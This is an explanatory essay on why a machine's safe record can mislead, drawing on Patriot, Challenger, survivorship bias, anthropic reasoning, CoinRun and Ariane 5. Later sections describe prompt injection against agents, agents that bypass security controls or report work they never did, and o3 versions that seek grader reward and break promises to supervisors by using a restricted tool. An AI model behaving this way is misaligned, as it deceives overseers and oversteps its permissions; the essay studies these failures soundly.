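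Each hour that the Patriot battery at Dhahran ran made it more likely to miss. Formulas that estimate reliability from failure-free operation assume a constant chance of failure, so they would have counted each uneventful hour as further evidence of safety.

Dhahran was a failure to fire at an enemy missile. The opposite error, firing at a friendly aircraft, did not occur in 1991, but Hawley mentions several anecdotal reports of close calls in automatic mode. He writes that "self-congratulation led to complacency", and then to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, and he urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious, but neither effort succeeded.

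#### The shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. In the same campaign, Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, according to *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024). Counting only ballistic missiles would give Patriot a success rate of 100%, even though two of its 11 targets were allied aircraft.

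Razin and Alexander say that confidence from earlier successes contributed to both Patriot shootings. They say the crews had the time and means to see that the tracks were not missiles, but the Army had trained them to trust the system. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, made the same point about training in 2005. Hawley names unwarranted reliance on the automation as a major contributor.

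Few of the crew members can have known the 1991 record from experience, so their trust in the system came mostly from instructors who taught them it was reliable.

Trust was only one of the causes. The Army had also reduced its crews' experience and training after 1991, and its board of inquiry criticised the training for relying on "rote drills". The automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision. Before the war, testers had run a few interception tests against aircraft, along with tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions, many with features that none of the tests had included. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss also pointed to a probable fault in the equipment that should have identified it as friendly.

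The second shooting followed from an attempt to learn from the first. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check a target again before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He had forgotten, or did not know, that a launcher at ready would fire at once. There was no ballistic missile where the track had been, and the interceptor's seeker locked onto the F/A-18 instead.

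The board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias.

The shootings vindicated Hawley, so he is not a neutral witness, but he wrote his warning 11 years before them. A specialist on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. That is good evidence that the shootings were predictable, but weaker evidence that Patriot's success in 1991 caused them, because the paper drew on general research about people and automation. Most plausibly, Patriot's reputation made the Army comfortable with the automatic mode and with less training, which left its crews less able to catch a false track.

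### Erosion as a safety factor

After each Space Shuttle flight, engineers found damage, measured it and discussed it at length, and NASA kept flying. The Army had no physical damage to examine after the close calls of 1991. The shuttle carried a crew and was not autonomous, but it is the best-documented case of an organisation treating damage as proof that the vehicle was tough.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers took the recovered boosters apart and found that gas had eroded one of the O-rings. They found more erosion after later flights, all of which landed safely. On January 28, 1986, on the 25th flight, gas burned through a joint, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch. All seven people aboard died.

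The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, described in an appendix to its report how officials had reasoned about an earlier flight. On that flight, the erosion went a third of the way through the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so the officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three.

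Feynman answered with the example of a bridge. Engineers may build a bridge to carry three times its expected load, which gives it a safety factor of three. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the design did not allow for cracks. Similarly, erosion was a sign that something was wrong with the joint, and the amount of ring left intact was not a measure of safety.

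A hypothetical calculation shows why the remaining two-thirds of the radius could be a misleading safety margin. If the depth of erosion averages a third of the radius and follows an exponential distribution, in which shallow damage is common and deep damage is rare, the chance that erosion reaches the full radius is e^(−3). About 5% of eroded rings would fail, despite the supposed safety factor of three. If the depth always stayed close to a third, the margin would be real. Officials therefore needed to know what made the erosion vary, and Feynman complained that they did not.

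JPL was in a better position with Curiosity's wheels than NASA had been with the Shuttle's O-rings. Its engineers had found the cause of the wheel damage and reproduced the damage on test wheels. The cracks also grew over kilometres of driving, so operators could stop and look, whereas O-ring erosion could go from harmless to fatal during a single launch, when nobody could intervene.

The flight record could not make up for this lack of understanding. Twenty-four flights without losing a shuttle give a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the chance of losing one on any one flight. Feynman found that managers put the chance at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the record gave little reason to prefer the managers' figure.

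#### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA came to accept erosion of the shuttle's O-ring seals. She called the process the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept a known departure from its standards because nothing bad has followed.

In her account, this happened one decision at a time. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it and judged it an acceptable risk. The next flight returned, which seemed to confirm their judgment. When worse damage appeared later, they compared it with what they had already accepted and stopped discussing the original standard of no erosion.

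Vaughan found that the people who accepted the erosion mostly followed NASA's procedures, held the required reviews and wrote down their reasons. An organisation can't protect itself from this kind of normalization of deviance just by telling its staff to obey the rules, because the accepted damage has become part of the rules. People often describe normalization of deviance as rule-breaking instead. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, for instance, summarises it as organisations getting away with ignoring safety protocols or relaxing their standards.

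Some people doubted that the erosion showed the O-rings were tough. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in the unusual cold, but their managers overruled them. Both groups knew that earlier flights had returned with damaged O-rings.

### AI agents that worked last time

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks in several steps. In an essay that Willison quotes at length, he argues that companies treat the models' output as reliable although they know it is not. A model may fail to follow its instructions, or it may follow an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page or email, which is known as prompt injection.

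Companies still let agents take consequential actions based on such material. Usually nothing goes wrong, and Rehberger says companies then become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". In his words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

As with the shuttle, companies know about the weakness and accept it because earlier tasks ended well. But engineers could measure the erosion of the shuttle's O-rings, while an agent's record of reading a thousand harmless emails doesn't show what it would do with a malicious one. An attacker can also wait until an agent has access to something worth stealing, so past tasks are not a fair sample of future ones.

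Rehberger's argument is an analogy, and the passages Willison quotes do not measure how much companies have relaxed their checks. A company could also have a good reason to relax some checks. If an agent only drafts emails that a person reads before sending, a successful attack may do little harm, and checking every step may not be worth the effort. The charge of normalization is fair when a company would have refused the same risk at the start and accepts it now only because nothing has gone wrong so far.

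#### Failures that users have lived through

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied how users judge the failures of agents they delegate work to. They defined failure as conduct that departs from what the user expected, such as making changes outside the task or reporting work the agent never did. They excluded tasks the agent was unable to do. In many of the failures, therefore, the agent finished the job but in a way the user did not want.

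The researchers sorted users' complaints on Reddit into 23 kinds of failure. In July and August 2026, they asked 73 experienced users to consider five kinds each. Participants read an example of each kind, said whether they had experienced it, and then rated on five-point scales how serious it was and how likely they would be to delegate again. The table shows how the ratings of people who had not experienced a failure differed from those of people who had.

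| Participant's view of the failure | Number of ratings | Seriousness | Willingness to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had experienced it | 187 | baseline | baseline |
| Had not, but found it plausible | 114 | 0.60 higher | 0.87 lower |
| Found it implausible | 64 | 0.84 higher | 0.98 lower |

This is what we would expect if living through failures made users tolerate them, but the study did not follow anyone over time, and the correlation has other explanations. Mittal and colleagues connect it to a known pattern in risky choice, in which people give more weight to risks they have read about than to risks they have experienced. They also suggest that experienced users know practical remedies. When an agent made unwanted changes, one participant discarded them all and redid the work by hand. The participant rated the failure as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again,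 but began checking every change instead of trusting the agent's summary.

The choice of participants may matter too. The researchers recruited people who often delegate to agents, so anyone who had given up on agents after a disaster was unlikely to take part. Participants who had experienced a failure may have been thinking of a mild one. People who like to delegate also give agents more tasks, so they have more chances to see failures. The analysis accounted for differences between participants and between kinds of failure, which makes some of these explanations less likely but does not rule them out.

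We also don't know which group judged the failures more accurately, because nobody measured how much harm they did. People who had only read about a failure may have exaggerated it. But users can't learn much from experience about failures they rarely notice. Participants gave their highest seriousness rating, 4.24, to agents that bypass security controls, though only five of the 17 people who rated this failure had experienced it. Across the 23 kinds of failure, those that people judged most serious tended to be the ones they thought hardest to notice.

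### Whether sacrifice itself raises commitment

In all these cases, operators accepted damage to get a result. Psychologists have also found that making a sacrifice for something can itself make people more committed to it. Two such effects are relevant, one involving trust and the other reliance.

Effort justification is the tendency to value something more because it was hard to get. In 1959 Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had some women read embarrassing sexual material aloud before joining a discussion group, while others had a mild initiation or none. All then heard the same dull discussion, and the women who had the embarrassing initiation rated it more highly than the rest. The usual explanation is that people dislike thinking they suffered for nothing, so they raise their opinion of what they got. If this applies to machines, an operator who has given up weekends to repair a drone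 may come to trust it more.

The sunk cost effect is people's tendency to continue with something because of what they have already spent on it. It can affect reliance even if trust stays the same. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that could spend its last million dollars on a plane that radar can't detect, although a competitor already had a better one. When the company had already spent nine million on the project, 85% chose to finish it. When the question mentioned no earlier spending, 17% chose to spend the million.

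Neither experiment tested trust in an autonomous machine, and the cases above can't show whether the effects extend to one. NASA could have kept flying the shuttle because of the large sums it had spent, the schedules it had to meet or the run of safe flights. Curiosity's operators had no other rover to switch to, so their continued use of it shows nothing about sunk costs. Effort justification depends on people choosing to accept a hardship, and the people who died at Dhahran and in the two aircraft had not chosen to suffer for Patriot. A proper test would give operators identical machines with identical records, randomly assign some operators to do laborious repairs, and then compare the two groups' trust.

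Razin and Alexander argue that sunk cost is not a fallacy in matters of trust. Someone who keeps trusting a system after a loss may be showing commitment and a willingness to forgive, because they believe it will eventually prove worthwhile. This is persuasive when the operator has gained something useful from the loss. An operator who has repaired a drone eight times probably knows its weak points, which is a reason to keep it. But neither forgiveness nor the money already spent makes the drone's next flight safer.

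Suppose that each of the eight repairs cost the power company $1,000. If it keeps the drone, which is damaged on 16% of flights, it can expect to spend an average of $160 per flight on repairs. A sturdier model costs $9,000 and would need a $1,000 repair on only 4% of flights, an average of $40 per flight. The new drone would save $120 per flight and pay for itself after 75 flights, so the company should buy it if it plans to fly 100 more inspections. The $8,000 already spent on repairs should not affect the decision, though the manager who approved them may find that hard to accept.

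## What is missing when only survivors are counted

The power company's mechanics could study their drone's broken parts because it always returned. If it had crashed into a reservoir, they would have had nothing to examine. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from surviving cases when the lost ones are missing from the data. The best-known example is from the Second World War, when American bombers returned from their missions full of holes.

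### Holes in returning bombers

During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald worked for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. He wanted to find out how dangerous a hit was to a plane, but he had no data on hits to the planes that went down. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of his wartime memoranda, uses an invented mission as an example. Of 400 bombers, 359 return. Of these, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four.

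Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down every missing plane, and that a hit is equally dangerous however many came before it. If a plane survives one hit with probability q, it survives two with probability q². Of the 400 planes, 240 took no hits, 68 returned with one hit, and 29 returned with two. The 68 are a fraction q of all the planes that took one hit, so 68/q planes took one hit, 29/q² took two, and so on. These numbers must add up to the 160 planes that were hit, which makes q about 0.85, so one hit brings down a plane about 15% of the time.

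The engines make up 26.9% of the plane's area, so about 269 of every 1,000 hits should land on them. Planes survive 850 of those 1,000 hits, and only 19.3% of the holes in the returning planes, or 164, are in the engines. The other 105 engine hits, about 39% of the 269, must have brought their planes down.

| Part | Share of the plane's area | Share of holes on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
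|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Everything else | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

The returning planes have twice as many holes in the fuselage as in the engines, yet a hit on an engine is about eight times as likely to be fatal.

This calculation needs information that the returning planes can't supply. Wald points out that if every hole were in one part of the plane, it could mean either that the enemy never hit the other parts or that no plane hit there ever came back. To decide between these explanations, he suggests calculating from the enemy's guns where hits should fall, or firing dummy bullets at a plane. Similarly, mechanics who have never seen a burnt-out battery can't tell whether the batteries never burn or drones with burning batteries never return.

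In the popular version, commanders wanted to add armour where they saw the most holes, and Wald told them to put it on the engines instead. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no advice about armour in the memoranda. But the story has some basis, since Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis recalled much later that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits.

### How failures leave a machine's record

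When a machine is lost, its data is often lost too. If a drone stores its flight data on board and uploads it after landing, the company's archive will contain only flights that ended in a landing, no matter how many drones were lost.

Surveys can also miss users who have quit. A company that surveys its current customers about a software agent will hear little from people who cancelled after the agent deleted their files. Mittal and colleagues' survey of experienced users had this weakness.

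Developers also choose what to publish. Suppose a robot has an even chance of completing each task, and a developer films it attempting runs of five tasks. On average, it will complete all five in one of every 32 runs, so a developer who films 32 runs can expect to get one flawless video. A viewer who doesn't know about the other 31 will greatly overestimate the robot's reliability.

### Twenty drones

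Suppose the power company buys 20 identical drones, each of which has a 10% chance of crashing beyond repair on any mission. Each drone flies until it crashes or completes 20 missions. Its chance of completing all 20 is 0.9^20, or 12%, so on average about 2.4 of the 20 drones will finish with perfect records. These drones are no better than the ones that crashed, and each still has a 10% chance of crashing on its next mission.

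If two drones survive and an operator sees only their logs, she sees 40 missions without a crash. The method for failure-free runs would give her a 95% upper bound of 7.2%, which is below the true crash rate of 10%. She would avoid this error if she had the records of the whole fleet, because the 20 drones fly about 176 missions in total and crash 17.6 times on average.

An operator can learn more from a drone's survival if the drones differ in reliability. Suppose ten of them crash on 1% of missions and ten on 10%, and nobody can tell which are which. About 8.2 of the better drones and 1.2 of the worse ones should survive 20 missions, so the probability that a survivor is one of the better drones is 0.87. Its chance of crashing on the next mission is 2.2%, compared with 5.5% for a drone picked at random from the new fleet. If only two of the 20 drones had been of the better kind, the probability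 would be 0.43, and a drone with a perfect record would more likely than not be one of the worse ones.

A perfect record can identify a good drone only if some drones are better than others and a failure could have appeared in the record. If an archive received files only from drones that land, a good fleet's archive would differ from a bad fleet's only in size.

How the operator came to see a record also matters. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a man who seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is weak evidence for the diet, because he could have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have good evidence for the diet.

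If a manufacturer has 20 drones that each have a 10% chance of crashing on any mission, there is a 93% chance that at least one will complete 20 missions without crashing. The manufacturer can therefore nearly always find a perfect record to show a buyer. A drone that the buyer picked before its first mission would have only a 12% chance of completing all 20.

### The anthropic shadow

Someone outside the fleet could have counted the crashed drones. Survival is harder to interpret when a failure would have killed the person counting. Philosophers and scientists have debated this problem mainly about natural disasters that could have wiped out humanity.

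Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who use the Earth's history to estimate the risk of human extinction will underestimate it. If a disaster had killed all our ancestors, we would not be here to find evidence of it. They call the part of history hidden in this way the anthropic shadow.

Their simplest example is a volcanic eruption so large that humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving it. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in any million years. Out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 would have no eruption in that time. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on only 50 of them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and the inhabitants of 50 of them, or one in 11, would find an eruption in their past. The true chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

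The gap widens as the disaster becomes deadlier. If nobody could survive an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, whatever the true rate. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events.

Ćirković and colleagues apply this to a well-known argument about particle accelerators. Some physicists had wondered whether a powerful collider could set off a process that would destroy the Earth. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered that cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions for about 4.5 billion years, and the Earth and Moon are still here. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this should not reassure us, because anyone who asks the question must be living on a planet that still exists.

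They don't think the bias affects every estimate equally. It affects estimates of hazards that could have killed our ancestors, and whose rates are still uncertain and come mainly from evidence on Earth. The estimated rate of exploding stars is less affected because astronomers can draw partly on other galaxies, where an explosion would not have killed them.

### Why survival may still be evidence

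Thomas accepts that survivors tend to have had a quiet past, but argues that Ćirković and colleagues overlook that long survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare. Survivors who take both facts into account should estimate the rate of eruptions at about the rate they observe.

Suppose a planet's people have lived through 11 periods of a million years each and find one eruption in their past. They are considering whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in 11 or one in two. As before, they have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

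| What they know | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| They survived all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% |
| There was one eruption, given that they survived | 9.9% | 39% |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% |

If they take their survival for granted and look only at the middle row, the record favours the higher rate by about four to one. This is the anthropic shadow. But the first row favours the lower rate by about 280 to one, so the two rows together favour the lower rate by 72 to one.

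The deadliness of the eruptions drops out of the final comparison. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived, is:

(number of ways to place k eruptions in n periods) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

Here p is the chance of an eruption in each period and q the chance of surviving one. Once the people know k, the factor q^k is the same for every value of p, so it doesn't affect which value fits best. The rest of the formula is the same as for an ordinary coin that lands heads k times in n tosses, and it is highest when p equals k/n. Ćirković and colleagues' more general model for a series of disasters contains the same expression.

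Thomas also compares Jack, who lives on the Earth, with Jill, who lives on Mars, where no eruption can reach her. Jill studies the Earth's history and could have found that an eruption had wiped out its people, so she can clearly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence. Jack knows everything she knows about the eruptions. The only difference is that he could not have survived to see a fatal one, and Thomas holds that evidence is just as strong when the person who has it could not easily have had different evidence.

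He illustrates this with a net whose holes are six inches wide. A woman who catches only fish longer than six inches has learned little about small fish, which seems to support the idea of a shadow. But if she knows somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the wide holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone doesn't determine what she can infer from her catch.

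Thomas finds the same omission in a 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. Humanity's age of about 200,000 years is much easier to explain if its natural risk of extinction is one in 100 million per year than if it is seven in 100,000. They worried that a species might need a very long time before any of its members could study their own past. If that took 200,000 years, humanity's age would provide no evidence about the risk under their adjusted calculation. Thomas answers that the adjustment takes for granted that humans lasted long enough to study their past, when their survival for that long is itself evidence of a low risk.

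One step in Thomas's reply is open to dispute. Suppose someone knows that a person called Jacob exists but doesn't know who she herself is. Finding out that she is Jacob would be less surprising in a world of ten people than in a world of 100, so it should make her lean towards worlds with few people, which fatal disasters produce. She therefore can't match her beliefs to the known chance of a disaster both before and after she learns who she is. Thomas thinks people should match them afterwards, when they know who they are, as people ordinarily do, but some philosophers disagree. This problem would affect Jill's reasoning as well as Jack's, though, so it doesn't restore the special disadvantage that survivors are supposed to have.

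*Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), a post on an effective altruism forum, had already questioned the argument and concluded that the simple estimate from past frequencies is probably fine. Its author added that he might well be missing something, because so many capable people accepted the anthropic shadow.

### An operator who would not have survived

Suppose a test pilot has made 50 safe flights in an automated aircraft whose failure would have killed her, while an engineer watched from the ground. If the reasoning of Ćirković and colleagues about certain death applies to her, she should conclude nothing from her safe returns and would have to rely on other evidence, such as ground tests, the design and the records of other aircraft. On Thomas's view, she and the engineer should draw the same conclusion from the same log, a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the chance of failure per flight.

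The fleet calculation gives a good reason to side with Thomas. If 1,000 pilots fly aircraft that crash on 1% of flights and another 1,000 fly aircraft that crash on 10%, about 818 of the first group and 122 of the second will be alive after 20 flights. All 940 survivors have perfect records, and none have been told which kind of aircraft they fly. Yet if every survivor says that hers is probably the safer kind, 87% of them are right, whereas a pilot who ignored her own survival would still think the odds were even.

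She should nevertheless look for the records of pilots who died. If all the aircraft are built alike, a crash that killed a colleague is at least as informative about her own aircraft as one of her own safe flights, and usually more so. A journalist who interviews her because she survived has weaker evidence than she does, since he could have found a survivor in almost any large group.

### Machines abandoned too early

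A pilot who overestimates her aircraft may not live to correct the mistake, and an operator who underestimates a machine may also never correct hers, because she stops using it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this second problem the hot stove effect. The name refers to a cat that jumps on a hot stove and afterwards would never jump even on a cold one, as Fujikawa puts it in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*.

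Suppose the power company's drones fail on 10% of missions, but mechanics can repair them afterwards. The company gives each new drone one trial mission. If the trial succeeds, the drone flies 19 more missions, and if it fails, the company puts it in a cupboard. Every drone in the cupboard has a recorded failure rate of 100%. The drones that stay in service have an average recorded rate of 9.5%, which is slightly too low because each one's trial succeeded. Averaged over all the drones, the recorded rate is nearly 19%, almost twice the true one. The company therefore slightly overestimates the reliability of the drones it uses and greatly underestimates that of the drones it gave up.

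Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias arises even if an operator only tries a machine less often after a bad start, rather than giving up on it. In his example, trial results vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of one. A learner makes two trials, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Her final average has an expected value of −0.14 and falls below zero 59% of the time.

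This happens because later trials dilute a good start more than a bad one. If her first two trials average +1, ten more will bring the expected final average down to about 0.17. If they average −1, one more trial will bring the expected average up only to about −0.67. She calculates every average correctly, so the bias comes entirely from when she stops.

A perfect Bayesian, who accounts for how few trials she has made, does better but doesn't avoid the problem entirely. Denrell finds that the errors cancel out across many such learners, but in his model with normally distributed results, most of them still underestimate, while a smaller number overestimate by more.

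The bias reverses if people run more trials after bad results than after good ones. Swapping the numbers in Denrell's example would give a final average of +0.14. A developer who keeps testing a robot after a poor result, but stops soon after a good one, will tend to overrate it even if she reports every test.

Much of the evidence for the hot stove effect concerns people and products. Denrell cites research that uses it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, since someone who has stopped dealing with a stranger can't discover that the stranger was honest. The effect can also distort online reviews, because few people buy a product with bad early reviews, and so few can correct them. A software agent can likewise look worse than it is if reviews by customers who left discourage others from trying it, but it can look better than it is if a survey reaches only the customers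 who stayed.

Giving up on a machine early can still be the right decision, because further trials cost money and may be dangerous. In the fleet where half the drones fail on 1% of missions and half on 10%, a drone that fails on its first mission has a 91% chance of being the less reliable kind, so the company would usually gain by replacing it. But if every drone fails on 10% of missions, the company would pay for a new drone no better than the one it replaced.

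## Why success does not show that a machine behaves as intended

Even if the power company kept perfect records of every drone it ever flew, including those that crashed and those now in storage, it could still be wrong about how they avoid cables. They might detect the cables, as the designers intended, or only follow stored routes around the cables on the company's map.

Bayes' rule shows how far a record can separate two such explanations:

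odds after the record = odds before it × (chance of the record under the first explanation ÷ chance of it under the second)

A drone that has made 50 clean flights might be detecting cables or following stored routes. If both kinds of drone complete 99% of flights on these routes, each had a 61% chance of 50 successes in a row. The ratio of these chances is 1, so the 50 flights don't change the odds that the drone detects cables rather than follows stored routes. The same is true after 5,000 flights, and for any mixture of successes and failures that both kinds of drone would produce equally often.

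The record is still evidence against other explanations. Suppose the company is initially 45% confident that the drone detects cables, 45% confident that it follows stored routes, and 10% confident that it is faulty and crashes on one flight in ten. Suppose also that the drone never crashes on these routes if either of the first two explanations is true. After 50 clean flights, the probability that the drone is faulty falls from 10% to less than 0.1%. The probability that it detects cables rises from 45% to almost 50%, and further flights on the same routes can't raise it above 50%. The company can therefore be almost certain that the drone is safe on its current routes but only about 50% confident that it behaves as intended.

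A safe flight past a new cable across the route is evidence that a drone detects cables rather than just following stored routes. Suppose a drone that detects cables avoids the new one 95% of the time, while a drone that follows stored routes avoids it by luck 10% of the time. One safe flight then multiplies the odds that the drone detects cables by 9.5, and two multiply them by about 90.

### An agent that learned to run right

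Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately created this problem in a simple video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

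The agent learned to play the training levels well. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skill. It had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. They express the inference from behaviour to goal with Bayes' rule. If τ is the path an agent takes and R is a goal it might have, then:

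P(R given τ) ∝ P(τ given R) × P(R)

In the training levels, an agent that pursues the coin and one that pursues the right-hand end would take nearly the same path, so the probability of the path given the goal, P(τ given R), is about the same for both. Anyone who believed after training that the agent was pursuing the coin was relying on their prior belief, P(R). That belief gave the coin too high a probability, because "go right" seems to have been easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect substitute goals to be easier to learn in general when they depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback.

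Even with the new levels, the researchers could not tell exactly what the agent was pursuing. It might have been heading for a tall wall that faces left, for example, and they needed more experiments before they could favour "move right" over "move to the wall". In a maze game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. An observer could not have learned from its training record whether it was following colour or shape.

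When the researchers placed the coin at random in only 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much better at finding it in new places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent could find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over the last fifth of it. Mazes required more variation. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the location as a guide until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large area.

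An agent with the wrong goal can also do well on a test that is too easy. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59% of levels with randomly placed coins, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent often ran into the coin on its way right, without seeking it out. If an agent that pursued the coin would get it 95% of the time, each coin collected multiplies the odds that the agent is pursuing it by only 1.6, while a single miss divides them by about eight. An observer who sees the agent run straight past a coin therefore learns much more than one who sees only the score.

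These were small programs playing arcade games, and nobody depended on them. They show that the problem can happen, but not how often it happens in larger systems.

### Pleasing the grader

Developers now also train large language models by reinforcement learning, usually with an automated grader that scores the model's answers. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model do the same thing.

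In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a way to distinguish models that behave as intended from models that seek reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed to match. They changed its beliefs by training it further on invented papers, news articles and textbooks that treated a false claim as fact. Stating the claim in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test.

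In the simplest version, the invented documents concerned two ways of writing the same piece of code. One copy of the model learned that graders prefer the first style and users prefer the second. Another copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured how often each copy used the first style:

grader gap = (rate when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

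The gap is positive if a model follows the grader and negative if it follows users. The comparison needs both graders and users because a model that had learned only that graders like the first style might begin to use it after concluding that users like it too, or just because the documents brought it to mind.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. The gap stayed small and fairly flat when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, so the models had not become more obedient to authority in general.

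The effect extended to honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without the tool. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of the model | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
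|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the company's leadership would have broken more promises in the second column than in the first. The late version broke far more in the first. An evaluator who saw it keep its word 91% of the time in the second case might have called it honest, although it broke its word almost as often when it believed the grader wanted it to.

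The researchers tested their method on models whose biases they already knew. They trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks each showed the largest gap in favour of the party it was trained to please. A model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 percentage points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model's gap changed much less, though Redwood had already judged that this model had learned to cheat less deeply.

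The study has limits. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so they were not the product customers used. Early in training, both sets of invented documents had the side effect of making the model break fewer promises than before, probably because all of them discussed honesty. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some situations but not others, so a large gap on coding tasks needn't mean a large gap in ordinary conversation.

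A test that separates two motives also does not rule out a third. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that researchers who look only for models that care about reward will miss similar motives that are at least as plausible. As in the example of the coin and the wall, different motives can produce the same behaviour, but here there are more than two to tell apart.

Højmark and colleagues also explain why developers may find reward-seeking hard to train away. Punishing bad behaviour works if it changes the model's goal. But a reward-seeking model can instead learn that the grader penalises this behaviour in this kind of situation, and then its later good behaviour doesn't show which kind of model it is. The late version of o3 had a longer record of rewarded answers than the early one, and was also more inclined to side with the grader.

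### Ariane 5

A machine with no goals can fail in the same way when its surroundings change. The European rocket Ariane 5 flew for the first time on June 4, 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, it swerved off course, broke up and exploded, destroying the four scientific satellites on board. An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

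The software ran in the unit that calculates the rocket's position and orientation from its motion. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never got that high. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit and the unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

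For Ariane 4, the engineers had identified seven conversions that might fail and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, after concluding that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right about Ariane 4. The calculation that failed had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the team kept it, partly because it seemed unwise to change software that had worked so well on Ariane 4. Nobody tested the unit with Ariane 5's own trajectory before the launch.

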